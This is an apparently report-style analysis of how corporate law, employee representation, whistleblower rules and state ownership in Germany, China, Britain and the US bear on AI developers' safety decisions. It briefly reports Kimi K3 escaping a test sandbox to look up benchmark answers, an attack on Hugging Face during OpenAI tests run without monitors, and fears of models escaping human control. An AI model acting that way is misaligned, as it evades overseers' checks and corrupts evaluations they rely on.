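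Both companies need more money than almost any private company has ever raised. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press in April that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets" for a company that sees computing power as a competitive advantage. OpenAI can stay private for safety reasons only as long as private investors keep funding its chips.

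## Employees on boards and works councils

Votes come with shares at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, but German law also gives votes to employees who own no shares. Codetermination (*Mitbestimmung*) is the legal right of employees to elect members of a company's board and, through works councils, to have a say in workplace decisions. In the inequality for delay, it mainly affects B, what the manager personally loses by waiting.

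### Who can outvote whom

In German companies with more than 500 staff, employees elect a third of the supervisory board, and in those with more than 2,000 they elect half. When a board is split equally, the chair can break ties with a second vote, and the shareholders' side picks the chair if the board cannot agree. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, point out that shareholders can therefore always outvote employees.

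Investors can dismiss a cautious manager whom the employee directors support, but only if the investors' own directors stay fairly united. On a nine-member board with three employee directors, a majority is five, so the investors need five of their six directors. On a 20-member board split equally, they need all ten of theirs plus the chair's second vote. Dismissal can also take longer on equally split boards, where the first ballot requires a two-thirds majority. If that ballot fails, a mediation committee has a month to make a proposal, and the chair can use the second vote only on the third ballot.

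Employee seats on a board best protect a manager from dismissal when investors disagree. If one founder or parent company picks every shareholder director, as would be likely at a developer structured like the American ones, the employee directors can delay a dismissal but not prevent it.

The supervisory board can also require its approval for certain types of decision, which at a German developer could include releasing a new model. The shareholders' side could still outvote the employee directors, who could discuss a release but not veto it. Employee directors also could not raise their concerns with the press, because they owe the company the same confidentiality as other board members.

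Companies can also easily fall short of the employee thresholds, which generally count only staff in Germany. The rules cover only companies formed under German law. A GmbH with 500 to 2,000 employees must set up a supervisory board, but its shareholders still appoint the managers and can give them orders.

The European company, or SE (*Societas Europaea*), is a legal form available across the European Union. A company must negotiate with its employees about board seats before becoming an SE. If the talks fail, a fallback rule preserves the level of employee representation that existed before the change. A company that converts with 450 employees has no employee directors to preserve, and hiring another 5,000 people does not usually require new negotiations. Researchers at the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the trade unions, found that roughly four in five SEs with more than 2,000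 employees in Germany did not give employees equal representation on the board.

AI developers could easily avoid giving employees board seats by converting to European companies (SEs) early, because they become important while they are still small. OpenAI had about 770 employees when its board dismissed Sam Altman. A German stock corporation of that size would have to give its employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board. If it had become an SE when it had 400 employees, it would not have to give them any.

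### What a works council can block

Works councils cover far more companies. Employees can elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, and Jäger and Schoefer put the share of German workers who have one at about 40%. Three sections of the law, which Gesetze im Internet's *Works Constitution Act* gives in an official English translation, bear on AI:

- **Section 80** entitles the council to the information it needs, and to an outside expert at the employer's cost. Luther's *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution law* explains that the law now treats an expert as necessary whenever the employer introduces or uses AI, so the council need not argue the point.
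- **Section 87** requires the council's agreement before the employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides.
- **Section 90** requires the employer to tell the council in good time about planned working methods, including the use of AI, and to discuss them. The council cannot refuse.

All three exist to protect the people who work with the technology. FGvW's *Artificial Intelligence and German labor rights* traces the AI wording, which parliament added in 2021, to a study commission that wanted to protect employees' privacy and prevent them from being overloaded. The practical guides have the same focus. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) covers employers that use AI for tasks such as recruitment and performance management. *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026),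 by the digital industry association Bitkom, recommends an agreement that covers staff training, liability and performance monitoring.

Selling a model to the public is a business decision, which the Act leaves to the employer. Employees come closest to having a say in it through the economic committee, a small body that the works council appoints in companies with more than 100 permanent employees. Management must inform the committee about production plans and projects that could substantially affect employees, unless doing so would endanger trade secrets. The committee can ask questions and give advice.

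These rights are limited even over workplace use of AI. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The employer could not see what staff typed, so it could not use the tool to monitor them, and section 87 did not apply.

At a frontier developer, though, workplace use of AI is itself a safety matter. A German works council could delay that use or bargain over its terms. It could also delay safety precautions. Software that monitors AI agents inside a company usually also records what employees ask them to do, so section 87 would probably apply to it. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and a council worried about surveillance might have wanted them off.

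### The German companies that build models

Aleph Alpha, of Heidelberg, is the best-known German AI developer. It had 350 jobs in January 2026 and planned to cut 50 of them, according to the EU agency Eurofound, which leaves it well below the 500-employee threshold for employee directors. Mukherjee and Pasquini reported for Reuters in April that the company, once seen as Germany's answer to OpenAI, had given up large general-purpose models for specialised business applications. These include Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry (Pforzheimer Zeitung, *Aleph Alpha*, 2026).

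Aleph Alpha's ownership is changing. In January the founder, Jonas Andrulis, still held 28% but no longer worked there, according to heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, had just under 14% and was buying about 6% more from Bosch. Both investors reportedly had a veto on certain questions, while the employees had none.

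In September Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to businesses and governments. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI giants* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the combined company will have more than 1,000 employees and headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and that the companies expected to close the deal later in the year. A German news agency report, Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026), calls the merger a takeover in all but name. Schwarz is leading Cohere's new funding round, and the Canadian government has agreed to put in up to $1.14 billion, according to The Next Web's *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E* (2026).

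The merger with Cohere moves Aleph Alpha further from codetermination, because German law gives employees no seats on the board of a Canadian parent. Employees could still get seats on the German subsidiary's supervisory board if it had more than 500 staff of its own, but that board would oversee managers whom Cohere chooses.

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, is smaller still. In June it called itself a 90-person lab in *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026). By October it had 100 people, split between Freiburg and San Francisco, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation with FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). Two American investors, Salesforce Ventures and AMP, led its last big funding round, which valued it at $3.25 billion.

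It is less clear whether employees have a right to board seats at DeepL, a translation company in Cologne that trains its own language models. DeepL is a European company (SE) and had around 1,000 employees worldwide in 2025. If it became an SE when it had fewer than 500 employees in Germany, its growth since then does not give employees that right.

One German model builder does answer to employee directors, through its owner. In July the software company SAP completed its purchase of Prior Labs, a Freiburg start-up, and it plans to invest more than €1 billion over four years, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Milliarden-Investition geplant*. Employees hold half the seats on SAP's supervisory board. SAP is an SE too, but employees already had equal representation when it converted, so the fallback rule favoured them. The board is unlikely to spend much time on Prior Labs' releases, since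 the models analyse tables of data and SAP has more than 100,000 staff.

### What researchers have measured

The best evidence on employee directors comes from a 1994 German reform. Until then, nearly every German stock corporation, however small, had to give employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board. The reform exempted small corporations formed after 10 August 1994, while older ones remained subject to the rule. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compares companies formed shortly before and after the cutoff. To account for any change in economic conditions between the two groups, it also examines limited companies formed on either side of the date, whose rules stayed the same.

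The study found that employee directors had no effect on wages, and could rule out a gain of more than about 4%. Employees did not receive a larger share of revenue either. Companies with employee directors had, if anything, slightly more capital, although economists had long predicted that they would invest less because owners would hesitate to build factories whose profits workers could bargain away.

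This finding helps the case for codetermination at an AI developer by weakening the fear that employee seats would leave the company short of money for computing. But directors who could not use a third of the seats to raise their colleagues' pay also seem unlikely to use them to stop a product launch, which hurts the case. The study is a weak guide to boards with equal numbers of employee and shareholder directors, because it covered only the one-third rule, mostly in small companies.

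In Finland, a 1991 law gave employees of companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation. Research by Jäger, Schoefer and Jarkko Harju found small gains in wages, larger gains in productivity, and at most small improvements in employees' health and job security. Finnish companies negotiate the form of representation with their staff, and in practice it mostly helps the two sides share information. This information sharing may be the more useful model for safety.

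None of these studies measured harm to people outside the company. The closest work is by Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols, who ranked large German companies by the strength of their codetermination. Companies with stronger codetermination were more likely to adopt concrete social policies, such as targets for cutting pollution, but no more likely to sign symbolic pledges. This is a correlation, and adopting a target does not show that a company cut its pollution.

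Employees seem to improve safety when they are the ones in danger. Alison Morantz found that unionised American coal mines had substantially fewer deaths and serious injuries than comparable non-union mines. Miners protect their own lives when they win safer conditions, but most of the people whom a dangerous AI model might harm do not work for its developer.

### Volkswagen's employee directors

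Volkswagen shows how much that difference can matter. From about 2008, its engineers fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American regulators exposed the fraud in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated that extra pollution from the 482,000 cars first identified in the United States would cause about 59 early deaths there.

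Few companies have given employees more power than Volkswagen. Employee representatives held ten of the 20 seats on its supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony, a shareholder with an interest in local jobs, appointed two more members. Together, the employee and state representatives could outvote the Porsche and Piëch families, who owned most of the voting shares. The law also required a two-thirds majority on the board to build or move a factory, so the employee representatives could block any such plan.

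The employee directors used their power to protect factories and jobs. No investigation has shown that they knew about the software. If they didn't, they were relying on managers for information, as the shareholders' directors were. If someone had told them, they would have had to choose between exposing the software and protecting diesel sales, which kept the workers who elected them employed.

Volkswagen managers had also secretly paid bonuses to Klaus Volkert, the head of the works council and a member of the supervisory board, to keep employee representatives friendly. The scandal broke in 2005, and a court sentenced Volkert to prison in 2008.

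Volkswagen would have scored well on the kinds of policies Scholz and Vitols counted. The Dow Jones Sustainability Index ranked it the leading carmaker days before its emissions fraud became public.

### China, Britain and the rest

China goes further than Britain or the United States in requiring employee directors. Under its revised Company Law, a company with 300 or more employees must have at least one employee representative on its board of directors, unless it has a board of supervisors that includes employees. Staff elect the representative through a congress or similar meeting, which the official trade union usually helps to organise. One director out of seven or nine can't block a decision, and a union under the Communist Party is unlikely to back a director who opposes a project the government wants.

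The rule covers Zhipu, which had more than 800 employees before it listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax's parent is a Cayman company, so the rule does not apply to it, but its mainland subsidiaries could be covered if they are large enough.

In 2016 Theresa May, then about to become Britain's prime minister, promised employees seats on company boards. Instead, since 2019 the UK Corporate Governance Code has offered listed companies three ways to hear from their workforce: a director drawn from the employees, a formal advisory panel, or an existing outside director responsible for workforce engagement. Companies may also use another method if they explain why. Most chose the outside director, who needs no election, and only a handful appointed an employee.

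| Country | Companies covered | What employees get | Frontier developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | More than 500 employees | A third of the supervisory board, or half above 2,000 | None |
| China | 300 or more employees | At least one director, or seats among the supervisors | Zhipu, and other mainland companies of that size |
| Britain | Listed companies that follow the code | A director, a panel or a designated outside director | None |
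| Japan | None | No right to seats | None |
| United States | None | No right to seats | None |

The code does not reach Google DeepMind's British company, which is not listed and whose staff have turned to a trade union instead.

In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2018 that employees should elect 40% of the directors of very large companies, but Congress did not pass her bill. After a door plug blew off a Boeing plane, the company's machinists demanded a board seat during their 2024 contract talks but did not get one. Anthropic voluntarily lets its employees vote on a few disputed matters.

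### Resigning, signing and reporting

American employees who think their company is reckless have mostly resigned or written letters. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led long-term safety research at OpenAI, resigned and publicly complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". His departure embarrassed OpenAI, but it also lost one of its best-known safety researchers to Anthropic. The influence employees gain by threatening to leave depends on how much the company needs them, and safety staff who leave can no longer see what happens inside.

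For years OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and warned that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press published them that May. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to give up such contracts and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts.

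California's SB 53 turned part of that request into law from January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent such reports.

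Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter. The quarterly reports give directors information that managers might otherwise have kept to themselves. Shareholders suing a Delaware board for poor oversight could also use them as evidence of what the directors knew.

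SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a problem has to rely on more general laws, and the protection does not cover disclosures to the press. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover employees and contractors at AI companies nationwide and let them report security weaknesses as well as violations of law. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

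Stock-market law fills some of the gap. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer has misled investors. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public, so an employee who thinks its prospectus misdescribed a safety risk can now report that to the market regulator with more confidence. OpenAI's staff will have to wait until their company goes public.

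European employees have stronger formal protections. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they allow employees to go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. German employers with 50 or more staff must run an internal reporting channel, a rule that covers Aleph Alpha even though the company is too small to be required to have employee directors. Britain has protected workers who report health and safety dangers since 1999, and Japan has recently added criminal penalties for employers who dismiss whistleblowers. These laws apply to local offices, so a researcher at an American developer may be safer reporting its conduct from London or Berlin than some colleagues in San Francisco.

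### Would employees vote for caution?

People who expect employee representatives to push for safety usually argue that employees see test results before the board does. Skeptics usually point out that many employees hold shares that could make them rich, as OpenAI's staff did when they threatened to quit over Sam Altman's firing in 2023.

Employees' shares give them only a weak reason to oppose an ordinary delay, however. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of shares in a company worth $500 billion, and a delay costs the company $1 billion, or 0.2% of its value. The engineer loses about $10,000, which many people would accept to avoid releasing a model they thought dangerous. If the delay lets a rival take the lead and the share price falls by a fifth, the engineer loses $1 million, which is much harder to accept. Employee shareholders might therefore accept a few weeks of extra testing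 but oppose a long pause, or anything else that threatens the company's survival.

Employee directors would also represent the whole workforce, in which safety researchers are a small minority. In Germany's largest companies, trade unions nominate some of the employee directors and one seat goes to senior managers. Directors chosen this way would know a great deal about pay and redundancies, but judging whether a model is deceiving its testers requires a specialist. Employees might well prefer to elect someone who promises to protect jobs or the share price.

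An employee director might have made the most difference before the Hugging Face attack, because the staff who saw the early warning signs would have had an obvious person to call if they thought the signs were worth reporting.

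## State ownership and party influence in China

The Chinese state owns some AI laboratories outright and has minority stakes in others. It also holds special 1% shares in certain internet companies, works through Communist Party committees inside firms, and decides which chatbots may be released to the public. These powers mostly change B, the leader's personal cost of a decision, and μ, the weight the leader gives to outsiders, because officials choose which harms to punish. An employee director chosen with the help of China's official trade union is one of the state's weakest means of influencing an AI developer.

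### Laboratories the state owns

China Telecom and China Mobile, two of the country's big phone operators, both train language models. The state owns them through parent groups with listed subsidiaries. The Communist Party picks the groups' top leaders, and the chairman is normally also the party secretary. A government agency grades the groups' performance every year. Officials can therefore tell either group to build, delay or withdraw a model, and replace anyone who refuses.

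In 2024 China Telecom's AI institute announced that it had trained a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) entirely on Chinese chips. This served the state's aim of reducing dependence on American hardware. There is no public case of officials ordering a state-owned laboratory to hold a model back for safety. The state has the most control over the telecom groups, where that control matters least because their models trail those of private developers.

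### Minority stakes

A minority shareholder can't control a company, but it can negotiate special rights. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in DeepSeek's June funding round, commercial investors such as Tencent accepted shares with no votes and agreed not to sell them for five years. The state's national AI fund got voting shares with no such restriction. It invested 1 billion yuan, which at a valuation of about $50 billion would buy roughly 0.3% of the company. That stake is too small to affect a vote, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the state rights that he refused to Tencent, which invested ten times as much.

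State investors supplied 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) that DeepSeek raised in October, up from 2% in June, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. DeepSeek doubled its target partway through fundraising because high-end Nvidia chips were getting more expensive and it wanted protection against an AI bubble, according to 财经网's *梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). State money is therefore helping to pay for computing power.

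The state supplied 27% of the money raised, but its share of the company is much smaller. Its October investment of about $4.3 billion would buy 5% or 6% of the equity at the $71 billion valuation that DeepSeek was reportedly seeking in July. Whether the new state investors got voting rights is not public.

StepFun, a Shanghai developer, has closer ties to the state. Its investors include Shanghai city and district government funds, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*, and the Hong Kong government's investment company, according to The Standard's *Stepfun Chinas AI Six Tigers finishes new US25b funding round*. Two people told Reuters that StepFun gave up its offshore holding structure because so much of its backing came from the state.

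Zhipu has taken money from several local governments. In 2025, funds linked to the city of Hangzhou joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan. Local governments usually make such investments to attract jobs and industry, so they have little reason to welcome a slow release. The Edge Singapore reported that Zhipu's backing also helped it win contracts from state-owned companies. A developer that depends on such customers could lose orders if it displeased officials, which raises C, the profit at stake, as well as B.

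### Golden shares and party committees

A golden share is a small stake that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. In 2021 a company set up by state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary for 2 million yuan and got one of its three board seats. The subsidiary holds licences for ByteDance's Chinese news and video apps. The Financial Times later reported that the state's director had a say over content, strategy and the appointment of senior managers.

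ByteDance, the company most exposed to a golden share, is also an important AI developer whose chatbot, Doubao, is one of China's most popular. But the share is in its media business and mainly concerns what people can read and watch. A similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023, but that stake does not cover Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models. No golden share is publicly known at DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot or StepFun.

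Party committees are far more common. The Communist Party's rules call for a party organisation wherever three or more members work, and the Company Law requires companies to support its activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major business decisions, usually before the board votes. In a private company, the committee has no formal power over the board, but it gives officials a source of information and managers an early sense of what officials want.

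ByteDance again provides the clearest example, though it predates the company's chatbot. In April 2018 regulators permanently closed its joke-sharing app over vulgar content. Within a day, the founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology in which he promised to strengthen the party's work in the company, build the right values into its recommendation algorithms, and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. This was a kind of safety spending, on a harm that officials cared about, and it required no shareholder vote.

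### Permission to launch, list and take foreign money

Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to register those that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment. Baidu had shown its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, when the first approvals came through. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were asking models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping.

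A technical standard published in 2024 requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

These powers can stop a public launch, which makes them stronger than any minority stake. But the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a developer can run a dangerous model internally without registering it.

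Regulators also control access to money. A mainland company needs the securities regulator's clearance to list in Hong Kong. In a variable interest entity (VIE), an offshore company, often in the Cayman Islands, controls a Chinese business through contracts instead of owning it. Only 28 of the 470 overseas listing applications filed by mid-April 2026 used a VIE, according to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026).

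Moonshot dismantled its variable interest entity (VIE) after Beijing made clear that an exemption was unlikely, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*. Investors had already put $2.2 billion into the offshore side, and their rights to sell or redeem shares had to be renegotiated. China's planning agency also told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to turn down American investment unless the government approved it, according to The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money*.

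A Chinese founder can hold a majority of the votes and still need officials' consent to raise money, whereas Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg face no comparable requirement.

### Who owns the developers in late 2026

| Developer | Who controls it | Known state interest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng | About 19% of the money raised in 2026; the national AI fund has votes |
| Zhipu | Founders' group, with 37% of votes before listing | Minority stakes held by local government funds |
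| MiniMax | Founder Yan Junjie | No controlling stake |
| Moonshot | Voting split not public; founder Yang Zhilin leads | No controlling stake known |
| StepFun | Voting split not public; founder Jiang Daxin leads | Shanghai city and district funds, China Life's private equity arm, Hong Kong's investment company |
| Qwen, Alibaba's model unit | Alibaba, whose partnership nominates most directors | None known in the unit; 1% of a media subsidiary |

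The figure for Zhipu comes from DIGITIMES, which reported in 2025 that the company had no single controlling shareholder. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, had a 20.8% interest when the company listed in January 2026, according to etnet's *Company Information*.

Caixin reported that Yang held about 79% of Moonshot's mainland company in April. That figure overstates his stake in the business, because outside investors held their interests in the offshore company, which controlled the mainland one by contract. Unwinding that arrangement should have brought those investors into the mainland company and diluted him.

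The state controls none of these six developers through its shares. In the inequality, f is the controller's share of lost profit, and Liang's f depends on his own stake much as a Silicon Valley founder's does.

### Which dangers officials punish

Chinese regulators have made clear to founders that content and data security come first, and they penalize individuals as well as companies. In 2022 the internet regulator fined Didi, a ride-hailing company, 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for mishandling data, a year after it listed in New York against regulators' wishes. It also fined the chief executive and the president 1 million yuan each.

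Catastrophic risk entered official documents later and with less force. A national framework published in 2024 acknowledged that AI could escape human control, and a 2025 update covered this danger in more detail, but both were guidance without penalties. Company Law requires companies to consider the public interest, but it also sets no penalty for failing to do so.

On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised to speed up work on AI legislation and on safety standards for every stage of a system's life. If those standards cover training and internal use, they would fill the largest gap in the 2023 rules. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that a runaway increase in AI's abilities could endanger humanity's survival.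 Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, knew of no stronger statement about existential risk in a publication of that standing.

Chinese managers read such journals for signs of what their superiors will want next, so the essay may raise μ a little before any law exists, but it does not yet give managers reason to fear for their jobs. Regulators can ask a chatbot 2,000 questions and count the bad answers, but no agreed test shows that a model will stay under control. Until one exists, officials will find it easier to punish developers for a chatbot's bad answers than for reckless training.

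The state set firm growth targets in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which calls for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. City governments also celebrate scale. Beijing's government publicised Kimi K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, and in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) it presented Zhipu's flotation as proof of the city's lead. An official who promotes a local company this way would find it awkward to ask it to slow down.

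Rivalry with the United States has a similar effect, since officials who fear falling behind have high "enmity" in the race model's terms. But the rivalry can also slow a company for reasons unrelated to safety. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips and the training runs failed.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, deliberately giving up some of the model's ability. It did this before publishing the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it. Publication can't be undone, so any precaution has to be taken beforehand.

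According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose during training, though nobody had set out to teach it. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks. It then gave two versions the same test, in which a model has three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, into a working attack.

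| Model | Attack tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The scores are Moonshot's own, reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left it far better at hacking than the model Moonshot had released in July. Attackers could also download DeepSeek's model, which scored 85.7%, compared with 90.5% for Moonshot's model before the cuts. The cuts therefore kept roughly five points of extra ability out of public hands.

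Moonshot also gave up little. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The company lost customers who wanted a model for security work and used computing power on a version it did not release. Both C and Δp in the inequality were small.

The reason for the decision is harder to establish. Moonshot's explanation, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), is that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its rule is to stay behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, which would permit increasingly dangerous releases as closed models improve.

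Moonshot may instead have made the cuts to satisfy Beijing. A week earlier, the commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find software flaws. A company can't filter its data, retrain a model and compare the results in a week, so the proposal could have caused the cuts only if officials had warned Moonshot in advance. No order from a regulator has been reported, and an order to the whole industry would presumably have covered DeepSeek too.

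Foreign pressure fits the dates better. In July the British and American governments' testing institutes examined Kimi K3 and found it well behind the best models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That month the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. In August K3 escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online.

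Moonshot was also preparing to list in Hong Kong, so it had to satisfy both Chinese regulators and foreign investors. An open model that helped criminals attack a power company would have worried both groups. The most likely explanation is a mix of this self-interest and some real concern. State ownership played no visible part.

### Are state-owned companies safer or cleaner?

State ownership could in theory make a company more careful, because a government bears harm that a private owner can ignore. Po-Hsuan Hsu, Hao Liang and Pedro Matos tested this idea on environmental issues by comparing state-owned companies with other listed companies in more than 40 countries. They used scores that a data firm compiles from company reports and other public sources. The state-owned companies engaged more with environmental problems, especially in the energy industry and in emerging markets, and this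 did not seem to hurt their shareholders financially.

This is the best evidence for state ownership as a safeguard, but it has two weaknesses when applied to AI. The scores give credit for policies and targets as well as for lower pollution. Governments had also already decided that they wanted cleaner energy, so managers were following a known priority.

According to official figures, China's large state coal mines had about one death per million tonnes in the mid-2000s, while township and village mines had more than five. The state mines were also bigger and better equipped, so ownership cannot explain the whole difference.

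Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie studied only large state mines from 1995 to 2005, when the central government handed control of them to the provinces and later tightened central supervision again. Deaths were higher under provincial control, which the researchers attribute to collusion, since local officials gained from the mines' output and could overlook dangers. The local governments of Shanghai and Hangzhou are in a similar position because Shanghai's funds have invested in StepFun and Hangzhou's in Zhipu, companies whose safety those governments might have to police.

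Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries and counted a company as politically connected if its leaders had once held senior government posts. Workers at connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at the other companies. The gap was smaller in provinces that made officials' promotion depend on meeting safety targets.

The same two researchers examined a national scheme, begun in 2004, that gave each province an annual ceiling for accidental deaths and limited promotions for officials whose provinces exceeded it. Deaths fell faster in provinces with stronger incentives. But reported totals bunched suspiciously just below the ceilings, especially in those provinces, so officials had apparently hidden some deaths as well as prevented others.

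Chinese officials can therefore make companies safer when their superiors count the harm and punish it. Workplace accidents kill people every year, so the deaths can be counted, but the disaster that *Qiushi* described has never happened. A promotion system based on annual counts would record nothing until after such a disaster, and it rewards officials for not hearing about near misses such as K3's escape.

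### How Washington presses developers without owning them

The US government is not known to own a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX, apart from index-fund holdings in federal employees' retirement plans. It has been willing to own shares in other companies, though. In 2025 it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel and received a golden share in US Steel as a condition of that company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan.

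The US government influences AI developers mainly as a customer. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early the next year it demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit.

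The label threatened more than one contract, because military contractors might have to stop using Claude in their defence work. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. OpenAI had agreed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcement.

In the inequality's terms, the US government raised both B and C for a company that kept a safety limit, and a rival gained from the dispute. Anthropic could publicly refuse, go to court and win a first ruling, which a Chinese founder could hardly do. However, the Chinese state has mostly pressured companies to restrict what their models will do, while the Pentagon pressured Anthropic to loosen its restrictions.

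The US government also puts pressure on Chinese AI developers, though it does not regulate them. It put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and its export controls limit the computing power available to every Chinese developer. These measures may slow the developers, but they also give Beijing a reason to treat each new model as a national achievement.

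## Labs inside larger companies in Britain and Japan

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and the team that develops Qwen is part of Alibaba. A wholly owned lab has no outside shareholders and often no independent board. Its parent company sets its budget, chooses its head and decides when its models reach customers.

In return, the laboratory gets money that does not depend on its next product. DeepMind lost more than £470 million in both 2018 and 2019, and in 2019 its parent wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. An independent developer with those losses would have had to keep persuading investors to fund it. Smith, writing for the news site Sifted, reports that until recently DeepMind ran largely independently on its parent's money and hardware and was free to pursue open-ended research, including on safety.

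The parent can still take that freedom back. If it breaks a promise of independence, the subsidiary is best placed to object, but the parent appoints the subsidiary's directors.

Belonging to a larger group also affects whether a lab has reason to delay. Under the hypothetical figures used earlier, the risk of losing the company is reason enough to delay if the company is worth more than $500 billion. Alphabet is worth far more than that, but a stand-alone lab might not be. However, a group with an older business to protect may lose more when a rival moves first.

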